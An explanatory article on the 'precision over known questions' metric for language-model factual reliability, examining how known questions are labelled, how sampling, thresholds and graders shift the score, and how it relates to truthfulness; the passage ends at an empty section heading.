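# Precision over known questions: measuring how often a language model answers correctly what it knows

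## What the metric measures and how it is defined

Precision over known questions measures the factual reliability of a language model. It is the share of questions the model answers correctly, out of those that an earlier test indicated it knows. A model that knows 700 of the questions in a test set and answers 525 of those correctly has a precision of 75%. The name comes from *UALIGN* (Xue, Mi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training a model to answer the questions it knows and decline the rest. Precision is one of the two scores the paper uses to judge whether the training worked.

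The setting is closed-book question answering, in which the model answers a short factual question without documents or a search engine. A correct answer therefore has to come from what the model learned in training, or from luck. Answers are a few words at most. One example question in UAlign is "Neil Armstrong was a pilot in which war?", with the reference answer "Korean".

The obvious way to score such a test is plain accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, but the same model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software running it picks one. Under sampling, the software draws the token at random according to those probabilities, so two runs on the same question can end in different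 answers. A setting called the temperature controls how much the runs vary. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, and the variation between runs should disappear. Even then, a small change to the wording of the prompt can change the answer.

Xue and colleagues give figures for this wavering in Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on 9,960 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They drew several answers to each question at a low temperature of 0.2. At least three quarters of the answers were right on 4,261 questions, and fewer than a quarter were right on 2,404. The other 3,295 questions, about a third of the set, fell in between. Chance is probably not the only cause, because the sampling procedure put a different worked example before the question each time, and some of the variation may come from those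 examples. Whatever the cause, scoring a single answer to one of these questions is a poor way to tell whether the model has the fact.

So a model can answer a question wrongly even though it has the knowledge to answer it. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this failure to articulate knowledge the "know–tell gap" in *FAITH*, a later training method with the same aim. Plain accuracy counts such an error the same as one from a model that never learned the fact, although only the latter model needs more or better knowledge. Precision is an attempt to measure only the errors that call for better use of existing knowledge.

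The evaluator has to divide the questions into known and unknown before scoring anything. A question is known if the model passes a test of knowledge on it, usually by getting at least a set share of several sampled answers right, and unknown otherwise. The threshold differs between studies; Xue and colleagues require only one correct answer in ten. "Knows" therefore means that the model passed the test, so a question known for one model may be unknown for another.

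### The six outcomes

The evaluator goes through the questions twice. The first time, the evaluator samples the model's answers and uses them to label each question known or unknown. The second time, the evaluator asks each question again under the conditions being studied and marks the reply as correct, incorrect or a refusal. A refusal here is a reply such as "I don't know", not the rejection of a harmful request.

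Each question is labelled known or unknown, and each response is marked correct, incorrect or refused, which gives six possible outcomes. Xue and colleagues abbreviate each outcome with two letters, K or U for the label followed by C, I or R for the mark. The table gives an example of all six, using an invented model and a test set of 1,000 questions.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
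| Known questions | KC = 525 | KI = 140 | KR = 35 | 700 |
| Unknown questions | UC = 15 | UI = 225 | UR = 60 | 300 |
| All questions | 540 | 365 | 95 | 1,000 |

The UC cell holds correct answers to questions classed as unknown. The model may have guessed correctly in the second pass, or the first pass may have drawn too few answers to show that the model knew the answer.

The UAlign paper's table of outcomes contains a misprint. It defines both UC and UI as unknown and "answered correctly", which leaves no category for wrong answers to unknown questions. Dong and colleagues reprint the table with UI corrected to "answered incorrectly". The misprint does not affect the formulas, where UI appears only as part of the total.

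### Precision and truthfulness

Precision uses the first row of the table and nothing else:

Precision = KC / (KC + KI + KR)

For the invented model, this is 525/700, or 75.0%. The 140 wrong answers and the 35 refusals on known questions both lower the score.

Xue and colleagues report a second score beside it, which they call truthfulness and describe as a measure of the model's honesty. It counts the two outcomes they want from a model, a correct answer where the question is known and a refusal where it is unknown, and divides by all questions:

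Truthfulness = (KC + UR) / (KC + KI + KR + UC + UI + UR)

Truthfulness here is (525 + 60)/1,000, or 58.5%, and accuracy is (525 + 15)/1,000, or 54.0%. The 15 correct answers to unknown questions count towards accuracy but not truthfulness, because Xue and colleagues deliberately exclude correct guesses. If the model had refused those 15 questions, its accuracy would have fallen to 52.5% and its truthfulness would have risen to 60.0%.

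The 21-point gap between precision and accuracy comes from the 300 unknown questions, which the model has little chance of answering correctly. Precision excludes these questions, so it doesn't measure whether the model refuses them or answers them wrongly. If the model had refused all 225 of the unknown questions it got wrong, its truthfulness would have risen to 81.0% and most users would have found it far more trustworthy, but its precision would still have been 75.0%.

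Precision also carries no information about how much a model knows. A model that knew 8 of the 1,000 questions and answered 6 of them correctly would have a precision of 75%, the same as the model in the table. Truthfulness does depend on the amount of knowledge, and one can write the dependence out. Let *s* be the known share, that is, known questions divided by all questions, and let *r* be the share of unknown questions that the model refuses. Then

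Truthfulness = *s* × Precision + (1 − *s*) × *r*

With *s* = 0.70 and *r* = 60/300 = 0.20, this gives 0.525 + 0.060 = 0.585, as before. Truthfulness is thus a weighted average of two success rates, one for each row of the table. The weights depend on the model and the test set. When a model almost never refuses, the second term is close to zero, and truthfulness is roughly the known share multiplied by precision. The model can then score higher on truthfulness by knowing more, without becoming more candid about its limits, so calling the score "honesty" overstates what it measures.

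In the main text of FAITH, Dong and colleagues define truthfulness just as Xue and colleagues do. The appendix repeats the formula but describes it as the proportion of correct responses among all provided answers, which is a different quantity, so the formula is the safer guide. For the invented model, 905 replies contain an answer (everything except the 95 refusals), and 540 of them are correct, or 59.7%. This is close enough to the formula's 58.5% that a reader could miss the difference, but with other counts the two can differ widely.

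### Why the name misleads

"Precision" has a different meaning here than it does in classification in statistics and machine learning. A spam filter's precision, for example, is the number of spam messages it flagged divided by the number of all messages it flagged. Its recall is that same number of flagged spam messages divided by the number of all spam messages it received.

Precision over known questions behaves like a classifier's recall. It divides the number of known questions the model answers correctly by the total number of known questions, just as a spam filter's recall divides the spam it caught by all the spam in the mailbox. For the invented model, this is 525 out of 700, or 75%. A filter that flags every message has perfect recall, even if it also flags ordinary mail. Similarly, a model that attempts every question doesn't lose precision for its false answers to unknown ones.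 Someone who reads "precision of 75%" in the classifier's sense will conclude that three out of four of the model's answers are correct, when only 59.7% are.

This metric resembles recall, but the two differ in how the denominator is set. A spam filter's recall is computed over messages that someone other than the filter has labeled as spam. Here, the model's own sampled answers determine which questions count as known, so a stricter or looser test of knowledge will change the score even if the model hasn't changed.

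The literature on honesty in language models uses "precision" in both senses. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses it in the ordinary sense, counting a refusal as the detection of an unknown question. Precision is then the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions, which is 60/95, or 63.2%, for the invented model.

### Recognising knowledge and expressing it

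Li and colleagues find in the same survey that most definitions of an honest model come down to two abilities. Self-knowledge is a model's ability to recognise what it knows and what it does not, so that it can admit a limitation or signal uncertainty. Self-expression is its ability to express its knowledge faithfully in its answers. A model may have only one of these abilities. It might refuse every question beyond its knowledge but still misstate many facts it knows, or it might state those facts reliably but invent answers to everything else.

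The survey describes two kinds of test for self-expression. In the first, the evaluator asks the same question in several forms, for instance with different spacing or wording, and checks whether the answers agree. This requires no judgement of what the model knows. In the second, the evaluator identifies what the model knows, builds a set of questions from that, and measures accuracy on the set. Precision over known questions is a test of the second kind. Its advantage is that it checks answers against the truth, whereas a model that repeats the same error every time would get a perfect score on a consistency test. However, any mistakes the evaluator makes in identifying the model's knowledge also affect the result.

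Precision and truthfulness both mix self-expression with self-knowledge. The invented model fails on 175 of the questions it knows. In 140 cases it gives a wrong answer, which is a failure of expression if the labels are right. In the other 35 it says it does not know the answer, which looks more like a failure to recognise its own knowledge. Precision counts both kinds of failure. Truthfulness is even more mixed, since 525 of the 585 successes it counts are correct answers, and only the 60 refusals show the model recognising a gap in its knowledge.

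### Where the metric comes from

*BeHonest* (Chern, Hu and colleagues, June 2024), a benchmark for honesty in language models, used this ratio before it had its current name. It divided the number of correct answers by the number of known questions and called the result the answer rate. It also included the companion score, truthfulness, under the name "self-knowledge rate". This score adds correct answers to known questions and refusals of unknown ones, then divides by all questions. The only substantive difference is in the labelling. *BeHonest* automatically counts a question as known if the model answers it correctly in the scored pass, so the UC outcome cannot occur.

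Chern and colleagues tested nine models on 4,579 answerable questions. Answer rates ranged from 88.0% (Llama2-7b) to 95.5% (GPT-4o), while self-knowledge rates ranged from 32.9% to 50.9%. They report that the models seldom admitted ignorance, so refusals of unknown questions added almost nothing to the self-knowledge rate. The models are old now, but the pattern shows how a system can do very well on the ratio now called precision and still get only half of the questions right in the sense of truthfulness.

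UAlign followed in December 2024 and appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Xue and colleagues do not cite BeHonest, and the two groups may well have arrived at the ratio separately, since it is natural to compute from a list of known questions. UAlign added the full scheme of six outcomes, explicitly included refused known questions in the denominator, and introduced the name "precision", which is arguably less clear than "answer rate". Dong and colleagues kept the name and both formulas in FAITH in April 2026, partly to compare their results directly with UAlign's.

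## Deciding which questions the model knows

The test of knowledge determines the denominator of precision before the model answers any questions in the second pass. The formula does not specify a test, and published studies have used very different ones.

Evaluators usually sample K answers to each question, grade them, and count the question as known if the number of correct answers reaches a threshold. This tests behaviour and assumes that it reflects knowledge. It is hard to tell from a model's internal workings whether it knows a fact, so *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), a paper on training models to admit ignorance, explicitly uses the accuracy of the model's answers as an approximation.

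### The rules in use

Xue and colleagues change the worked example with each of their ten draws because a model's answers depend on what comes before the question. They chose the low temperature as a compromise between accuracy and variety. Dong and colleagues copy the method but draw six answers. They describe six as UAlign's setting, although the UAlign paper reports ten.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a much stricter rule to build the "Idk" (I don't know) dataset for *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* They also draw ten answers, but by default they count a question as known only if all ten are right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sort questions into four grades instead of using a single cut-off.

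| Work | Answers drawn per question | When the question is known |
|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues (UAlign) | 10 at temperature 0.2, each after a different worked example | At least 1 of 10 right |
| Dong and colleagues (FAITH) | 6, drawn in the same way | At least 1 of 6 right |
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | At least 1 of 10 right |
| Chern and colleagues (BeHonest) | 1 by greedy decoding; 20 more at temperature 0.7 if that one is wrong or a refusal | Greedy answer right, or more than a quarter of the 20 right (at least 6) |
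| Cheng and colleagues (Idk dataset) | 10 | All 10 right |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Greedy and sampled answers, over several prompts | Four grades: greedy answers always right (HighlyKnown), greedy answers sometimes right (MaybeKnown), only sampled answers ever right (WeaklyKnown), never right (Unknown) |

The choice of rule greatly affects how many questions count as known. In Xue and colleagues' TriviaQA results for Llama-3-8B, 76% of the questions had at least a quarter of their sampled answers right, so at least 76% pass the one-in-ten rule. Only 43% had three quarters or more right, so at most 43% could pass a rule that requires ten out of ten.

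Researchers devised most of these rules to prepare training data. Xue and colleagues, for example, replace the reference answer to every unknown question with "Sorry, I don't know." and train on the result. The papers mostly justify their thresholds by how well the trained model behaves, or don't justify them at all, and a threshold that works for training isn't necessarily good for measurement. A paper's description of a known question can also sound stricter than its threshold. Yang and colleagues describe a known question as one that the model can answer consistently, yet their threshold of 0.1 counts a question as known even if nine out of ten answers are wrong.

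FAITH has a stricter label as well as its lenient one. It splits known questions by whether all six answers have the same meaning. If they do, and at least one is right, all six should be right, apart from grading errors. The other known questions have a mix of right and wrong answers, which Dong and colleagues read as "insufficient mastery of the knowledge to express it accurately". Both groups count equally in the denominator of precision.

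### How the number of draws changes the score

Suppose that each draw is right with probability *p* and that the draws are independent. One draw is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and all K draws are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^K. Under a rule that requires only one right answer, the chance that a question counts as known is therefore

P(known) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^K

For any *p* above zero, the chance that a question passes rises towards 1 as the number of draws, K, grows. A question the model gets right one time in ten has a 10% chance of passing with one draw, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty.

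To see the effect on precision, take an invented model and 1,000 questions. The model answers 500 of them correctly with probability 0.95, 300 with probability 0.3 and 200 with probability 0.02. It never refuses. After labelling, the evaluator draws one fresh answer per question and scores it. If *w* is each question's chance of passing, the expected precision is very nearly

Expected precision ≈ Σ *p* × *w* / Σ *w*, with *w* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^K

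where both sums run over all the questions.

| K | Expected number of known questions | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 569 | 84.1% |
| 6 | 788 | 70.5% |
| 10 | 828 | 68.0% |
| 20 | 866 | 65.4% |
| 50 | 927 | 61.2% |

The model is the same in every row. With one draw, the known set consists of about 475 questions from the reliable group, 90 from the middle group and 4 from the group that the model almost never gets right. With ten draws, nearly all of the first two groups count as known, along with 37 questions from the third. By fifty draws, the known set includes 127 questions from the third group, of which the model will get only two or three right in the second pass. As K grows further, every question eventually counts as known, and precision falls to 56.9%, the model's accuracy on all the questions.

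The same model can have a precision of 84% at K = 1 and 68% at K = 10. Scores from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same labelling rules, and even then the mix of easy and borderline questions affects the comparison.

Xue and colleagues constructed training data with K = 1, 4, 7 and 10, so each value of K produced a different trained model. Precision and truthfulness both rose as K increased, though the gains were smaller at higher values. The experiment shows that better labels help training up to a point, but it doesn't isolate the effect of K on the measurement, which would require holding the model fixed.

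### Independence and temperature

The formula assumes independent draws with the same *p*, and neither condition holds exactly. In UAlign the worked example changes from draw to draw, so *p* changes too. If the draws are otherwise independent, a question passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*_K), which is never lower than the formula's result for the average *p*. For example, if half of the worked examples give the model a 50% chance of the right answer and the other half give it no chance, the average *p* is 0.25, and the formula gives 94.4% for ten draws. With five draws of each kind, the true probability is 96.9%.

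The error is much larger in the other direction. If the evaluator picks one of those worked examples at random and uses it for all ten draws, the question has a 50% chance of getting an unhelpful example, in which case it will fail however many draws are made. Its overall chance of passing is therefore about 50%. Because the ten draws can all fail for the same reason, they provide far less information than ten separate tests. UAlign and FAITH sensibly guard against this by varying the prompt.

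Temperature changes *p* itself. Lowering the temperature raises each token's probability to a higher power and rescales the results, which favours the most likely token. For example, a question might have two candidate answers, each one token long, with the right one having a probability of 20% at a temperature of 1. The question would then pass the one-in-ten rule 89% of the time. At a temperature of 0.7, the right answer's probability falls to 12.1% and the question would pass 73% of the time. At 0.2, the probability falls to 0.1% and the question would pass 1% of the time.

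A one-in-ten rule at a temperature of 0.2 is less lenient than it sounds, at least when the right answer is second in the model's ranking. At a temperature of zero, repeated draws from one prompt would all be the same, so a larger K would add nothing. The UAlign and BeHonest thresholds also can't be compared on a single scale of leniency, because the share of right answers at 0.2 measures something different from the share at 0.7.

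Xue and colleagues use a temperature of 0.2 in both passes, which removes one source of mismatch, but their prompts still differ. The labelling prompt has one worked example, while the prompt for their basic untrained comparison has two. In general, the evaluator needs two probabilities per question, one for labelling, which determines whether the question enters the denominator, and one for scoring, which determines how often it adds to the numerator.

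### FAITH's argument for six draws

Most researchers choose K by convention or to limit computation. Dong and colleagues justify K = 6 statistically. They assume that a model which has the relevant knowledge answers correctly with a probability of at least 0.5. Such a model would then give six wrong answers in a row with a probability of at most 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. This is below the conventional 5% level, so they call a question unknown after six wrong answers. Five would have sufficed, since 0.5⁵ is 3.1%.

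The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on the starting value of 0.5, for which Dong and colleagues give no evidence. If the model produces the right answer 30% of the time, six failures have a probability of 11.8%. At 10%, the probability is 53%, so the test misses the fact more often than it detects it. Ruling out a success rate of 30% or more at the same 5% level takes 9 draws, ruling out 10% takes 29, and 2% takes 149.

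The assumption also conflicts with the metric's purpose, which is to expose the know–tell gap. Assuming that a model answers correctly at least half the time when it knows the answer means assuming that the gap is small on every question. The questions with the widest gap are then the most likely to be placed in the unknown row. A fact that the model never produces when sampled will be missed at any K.

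A second difficulty is that the rule requires fairly good evidence to classify a question as unknown but very little to classify it as known. Dong and colleagues say that one right answer in six shows that the model has the knowledge "with a very high probability", but they give no calculation for this claim. A single success is weak evidence about *p*, since a question with a success rate of only 1% has a 5.9% chance of producing at least one right answer in six draws. At the 5% level, one success in six excludes only success rates below about 0.9%.

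Sampling time is a poor reason to stop at six draws when answers are short. Xue and colleagues timed their sampling of 10,000 questions on four A100 processors. With Llama-3-8B, one draw per question took 18 minutes and ten draws took 25. With Llama-3-70B, the time rose from 1 hour 18 minutes to 2 hours 12 minutes. An evaluator who wants a finer estimate of each success rate therefore usually has time for more draws. As the worked example shows, however, extra draws are safe only if the threshold rises with them. Compared with ten draws and a threshold of one right answer, twenty draws make a worse list if the threshold stays at one and a better-founded list if it rises to six.

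### Lucky guesses

A model may answer correctly by guessing, and this risk depends mainly on how many plausible answers the question has. Somebody who knows nothing about William Golding is unlikely to name him as the author of *Lord of the Flies*. Other questions have only a few plausible answers. One of Xue and colleagues' worked examples is "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?", with the reference answer "alpha decay". A model that has learned only the names of the three common kinds of decay can guess the right answer one time in three.

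Repeated sampling makes the problem worse. If each draw were a fresh guess among three answers, the question would pass the one-in-ten rule 98.3% of the time. In the second pass, the model would guess again and be wrong two times in three. Those wrong answers would be counted in the precision score as failures to express knowledge, even though the model never had that knowledge.

Multiple-choice questions are worse, because the model can pick from the listed options without knowing the answer. With four options, a model that guesses at random each time passes the one-in-ten rule 94.4% of the time, FAITH's one-in-six rule 82.2% of the time, and BeHonest's requirement of six right answers in twenty 38.3% of the time. This is why it matters that Dong and colleagues removed the options from SciQ, a collection of multiple-choice science exam questions, and asked the model to produce the answer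 itself. The decay question shows that a question can still have only a few plausible answers after its options are removed.

An evaluator who can estimate how often guesses are right by luck can set the threshold accordingly. If a guess has a 25% chance of being right, requiring six right answers in ten draws lets through 2.0% of the questions on which the model is purely guessing. If the chance is one in three, the threshold should be seven. If the chance is only 2%, two right answers are enough, since requiring one lets through 18.3% of guessed questions and requiring two lets through 1.6%.

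These figures assume that the model's guesses are independent across draws, which is doubtful at a low temperature. A model that doesn't know the fact may slightly favour one answer, and at a temperature of 0.2 it may then give that answer almost every time. If that answer happens to be right, the question passes even the ten-out-of-ten rule, and the model will probably get it right again in the second pass. No threshold can exclude such a question, because the model answers it just as it would if it knew the answer. The question therefore raises precision, whereas questions that pass through independent guesses lower it. Rewording the question, or avoiding questions with few plausible answers, is more likely to help than changing the threshold.

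### Using the scored answer as the label

In the worked example above, the invented model scored 84.1% on fresh answers. The score goes up if the evaluator instead scores an answer that was also used to label the question. In the extreme case, K = 1, a question counts as known if its one labeling answer is right, so scoring that same answer gives a meaningless precision of 100% for every model that gets any question right.

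The bias shrinks with more labelling draws, because any of the other draws can also put the question on the list. With ten draws, the invented model's expected precision is 68.7% if the scored answer is one of them, compared with 68.0% if it is a fresh answer.

BeHonest's procedure falls between these cases, and its bias is larger than one would expect from the number of draws. Chern and colleagues score the greedy answer. If that answer is right, the question enters the denominator without further testing, but if it is wrong, the question enters only when at least 6 of 20 further answers are right.

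A group of hard questions shows the imbalance. Suppose a model gets 200 out of 1,000 right under greedy decoding, and gives the right answer to each of the other 800 in 20% of resamples. About 157 of those 800 will have at least six right answers in twenty resamples. BeHonest's answer rate would then be 200/357, or 56%, even though the model's accuracy on the full 1,000 is 20%. This may partly explain why BeHonest's published answer rates are so high, although the higher threshold would also raise them.

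The evaluator can easily avoid using the same answers for labelling and scoring by using the first-pass answers only to label questions and generating a new answer to score. If the scored answer comes from greedy decoding, the labelling answers should come from sampling or from different prompts.

### Choosing the model that defines the known set

Training changes which questions a model answers correctly, so a study of a training method can take its list of known questions from either the original model or the trained one. This choice can reverse a result. Xue and colleagues do not state which list they used to score their trained models.

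The invented model from the first section knows 700 questions and answers 525 of them correctly, a precision of 75.0%. Suppose training makes it forget 100 of those questions, 50 of which it used to answer correctly, and changes nothing else. On the original list of known questions, its precision falls to 475/700, or 67.9%. On a new list made after training, which leaves out the forgotten questions, its precision rises to 475/600, or 79.2%, even though the model has got worse.

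A similar effect can hide real progress. Suppose instead that training raises the number of right answers on the original 700 questions from 525 to 560, and raises the success rate on 100 formerly unknown questions to 40%. Nearly all of the 100 will now pass the one-in-ten rule and join the list of known questions. Precision rises from 75% to 80% on the original list, but on the new list it is (560 + 40)/800, or 75%, the same as before training.

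Training can change how many questions a model usually answers correctly. Xue and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B before and after UAlign training. The number of TriviaQA questions with less than a quarter of the answers correct fell from 2,404 to 2,116, and the number with at least three quarters correct rose from 4,261 to 4,469. A list of known questions based on the trained model would probably be longer than one based on the original, with many of the added questions near the borderline.

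Training a model to refuse adds another problem. If the trained model declines a question in all ten labelling draws, the question becomes unknown on that model's own list, even if the original model knew the answer. The question is then left out of the precision calculation, and the refusal counts as a success under truthfulness.

Yang and colleagues take the questions that the original model answered correctly at a temperature of zero and report how many the trained model refuses, which they call the over-conservativeness score. They do not measure how many the trained model now gets wrong, because they consider forgetting during training a separate matter from dishonesty. Precision over the same questions counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures.

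Yang and colleagues had the Llama-2 model under study write 1,000 simple questions with answers, across 22 topics. They reasoned that a model is likely to know the answers to its own questions. The original model answered all 1,000 correctly, and it scored 96.8% when an added instruction allowed it to say it couldn't answer. A version fine-tuned on TriviaQA's reference answers scored 87.7%. It never refused, so the other 12.3% were wrong answers to questions the original model had answered correctly. Yang and colleagues suspect the training data, because the model could hardly have known the answers to about a quarter of the questions, and training on these may have taught it to invent answers. If the evaluator had used the fine-tuned model to draw up a new list of known questions, the score could have missed many of these errors.

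The original model's list leaves out questions that the original model failed but the trained model can answer, whether it learned the answer or became able to express it. The list is also unfair to an unrelated model, which may know just as much but different things. The original model's list is the better choice for questions such as whether a training method helped the model say what it already knew, and the same list should be used for every method that starts from that model. When unrelated models are compared, each needs its own list, drawn up under the same rule.

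### Strict and lenient thresholds

With the number of draws fixed at ten, the threshold affects the invented model's score at least as much as K did. This is the same model as before, with 500 questions it answers reliably, 300 middling ones and 200 it almost never gets right.

| Right answers required out of 10 | Expected number of known questions | Expected precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 828 | 68.0% |
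| 2 | 758 | 72.7% |
| 5 | 545 | 89.6% |
| 10 | 299 | 95.0% |

One argument for a lenient threshold is that Xue and colleagues want to bring out facts that a model has learned but is unsure about, and a strict rule removes these facts. If a question must be answered correctly ten times out of ten, almost none of the 300 middling questions stay on the list, and almost all of the know–tell gap that a training method could close is lost with them. A high score is then almost guaranteed, because the evaluator is repeating questions that the model has just answered correctly every time. The strict rule also discards about 200 of the 500 questions that the model answers correctly 95% of the time, since one wrong answer in ten is enough to exclude a question. For open questions with thousands of possible answers, one correct answer is also stronger evidence of knowledge than it may appear from the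 count alone, because a guess would rarely be right.

The label "known" should mean what readers take it to mean, which favors a strict threshold. Few people would say that a student knows a fact after one right answer in ten attempts. A lenient rule also lets in lucky guesses and grading errors. If the grader wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, a question that the model always gets wrong has a 9.6% chance of passing at least once in ten draws, but it will almost never pass five times. Strict labels also suit evaluators who use the metric to check whether a new prompt or a round of training has disturbed facts that the model used to state reliably. They need a list on which the original model scores close to 100%, so that a drop is easy to see.

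Any threshold discards information. Depending on where it is set, it treats a question with one right answer out of ten the same as one with ten, or a question with nine the same as one with none. Yang and colleagues give some evidence that the lost detail matters, though for training rather than measurement. They compared their one-in-ten rule with a method that kept all ten sampled answers as separate training examples and turned only the wrong ones into refusals. The second method raised the refusal rate from 47.7% to 67.7% on questions that the original model had failed and the trained one still didn't get right, but also from 9.9% to 15.9% on questions that the original model had answered correctly. It also used ten times as many training examples, so the graded labels may not account for all of the difference.

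A threshold of two or three right answers in ten looks like a better default than one for measuring the know–tell gap on open questions. In the invented example, raising the threshold from one to two removes about 33 of the 37 questions the model almost never gets right and keeps 255 of the 300 with middling success rates. This recommendation rests on made-up success rates, and the higher threshold would exclude more facts for a model that has more of them in the range below 20%.

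## Grading the answers and computing the score

Each step of the second pass, from choosing the prompt to grading the reply, can change the score by several points, even if the model and the list of known questions stay the same.

### Producing the test answer

Changing the prompt alone can change precision substantially. Xue and colleagues tested the untrained Llama-3-8B with two plain worked examples in the prompt, and also with longer examples that included relevant facts before the answer. On TriviaQA, precision was 76.2% with the plain examples and 66.7% with the longer ones. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, it was 50.3% with the plain examples and 57.3% with the longer ones.

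Temperature also affects the score, especially if it changes between the two passes. If a question has two possible one-token answers, switching from sampling to greedy decoding turns a success rate of 40% into 0% and one of 60% into 100%. Yet either question would almost certainly pass a test that requires at least one correct answer in ten samples.

*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) changes the temperature in this way for models that answer questions about images. It counts a question as known if at least seven of ten answers sampled at a high temperature are right, but takes the test answer from greedy decoding. The untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only 45.8% of the test set correctly without worked examples, although about 60% of the questions were known. Its precision was therefore at most about 76%, even if every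 correct answer fell on a known question. One would expect greedy decoding to do better on questions the model usually gets right when sampled. A different prompt, grading errors or luck in the labelling could all explain the shortfall, and the published figures don't separate their effects.

The simplest remedy is to sample both sets of answers from the same pool of prompts at the same temperature, and to use new samples for scoring. The prompts or temperature can differ when the study is about that difference.

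One sampled answer per question is enough for an unbiased score, but the score will vary from run to run. The invented model from the previous section has about 828 known questions under the one-in-ten rule and an expected precision of 68.0%. With one answer per question, random variation in the answers alone gives its score a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Averaging ten answers per question reduces this to about 0.35 points. When answers are averaged, each question should contribute its shares of correct, incorrect and refused answers, so that KC, KI and KR still add up to the number of known questions.

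### Matching the reply to the reference

Exact match accepts a reply only if it is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation. It would reject "the Korean War" if the reference is "Korean". Xue and colleagues compared three looser rules on 20 replies that exact match had misjudged.

| Rule | Accepts the reply if | Failures on the 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (EM) | it is identical to the reference | 20 |
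| Positive-EM (PEM) | the reference contains it | 16 |
| Recall-EM (REM) | it contains the reference | 6 |
| Positive-Recall-EM (PREM) | either one contains the other | 2 |

PEM recovers 4 replies and REM recovers 14. A reply could be in both groups only if it were identical to the reference, so the groups don't overlap and PREM recovers 18. Xue and colleagues adopted PREM for their evaluation, and Dong and colleagues use it to label known questions in FAITH.

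All 20 replies in this sample were correct answers that exact match had rejected, so the sample can show only false rejections. A rule that accepted every reply would have had no failures. To find false acceptances, an evaluator has to check wrong answers as well.

Replies that PREM wrongly accepts are easy to construct. For the question about the least dangerous radioactive decay, the reference is "alpha decay". The reply "decay" doesn't answer the question, but PREM accepts it because the reference contains it. PREM also accepts "beta decay, not alpha decay", because that reply contains the reference. Even an empty reply can pass, since common programming languages treat an empty string as part of every string.

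Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, measured both kinds of error on 141 answers that human annotators had judged right or wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accepting any reply that contains a reference answer cut the false rejections to 19 but also accepted 2 wrong answers. Exact match therefore marked 47.5% of the answers correct, containment 69.5% and the annotators 81.6%. Faulty references caused errors as well as differences in wording. In an audit of 52 questions, Feng and colleagues found 11 whose reference answers were partly wrong.

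Grading errors affect precision differently from plain accuracy because the same grader normally also decides which questions count as known. If a model always gives a correct answer in wording the grader rejects, the question isn't counted as known, so precision doesn't fall. Varied wording can lower precision. Suppose a model answers "Korean" 60% of the time and "the Korean War" 40% of the time, and both are correct. If the grader uses exact match and accepts only "Korean", the question will pass the one-in-ten test, but the grader will then mark 40% of the test answers wrong. These errors look like a know–tell gap but reflect only a difference in wording. Consistent false acceptances raise the score. If a model always gives the wrong answer "decay" and the grader accepts it under PREM, the question counts as known and then as correctly answered.

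### Using a model as the grader

Many evaluators now use a second language model to grade each reply, given the question and the reference answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), such a judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% of the sampled replies to factual questions with a single answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports a judge accuracy of about 92% on 250 short questions. For questions whose answers are lists, *ListQA* (2026) reports 92.8% agreement with human labels on 3,313 list items.

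Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If 90% of answers are correct, a grader that accepts everything will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The judge in *ListQA* had a kappa of 0.793, modestly higher than the 0.735 for a rule based on word overlap.

Human graders also disagree with each other. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two of the researchers graded the same 235 replies and agreed on 95.7% of them. The model judge, GPT-4o, agreed with one researcher on 90.2% and the other on 86.0%.

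Agreement rates don't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient, which determines how the score shifts. Feng and colleagues measured both tendencies on 384 answers from five older systems, including GPT-4. Their strict error is the average credit that a grader withholds from correct answers, and their lenient error is the average credit it gives to wrong ones. If a share *P* of the answers is really correct, the grader will report

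Measured share = *P* × (1 − strict error) + (1 − *P*) × lenient error

The last column of the table applies this formula to a set of answers of which 75% are correct.

| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Measured share if 75% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 13.7% |
| Reply contains a reference | 0.284 | 0.058 | 55.2% |
| Model judge, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 | 60.8% |
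| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 70.7% |

FactForm is Feng and colleagues' own grader, which consults Wikipedia when a reply doesn't match a reference. The errors in the table may be larger than those in an ordinary test. Chatbots often reply in full sentences, which exact match almost never accepts. The researchers also stratified the sample by whether the dataset's own labels marked an answer correct, which may have given extra weight to correct answers missing from the references. The model judge tended to reject those answers too, because it was given only the references. But it made fewer errors than FactForm on answers that the dataset had marked correct, so looking up facts doesn't always improve grading.

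Some judges also give no verdict on some answers. In Feng and colleagues' development tests, between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct, so counting such answers as wrong would unfairly lower the score. A person should grade them, along with a random sample of the answers that the judge accepted and rejected.

### Separating refusals from wrong answers

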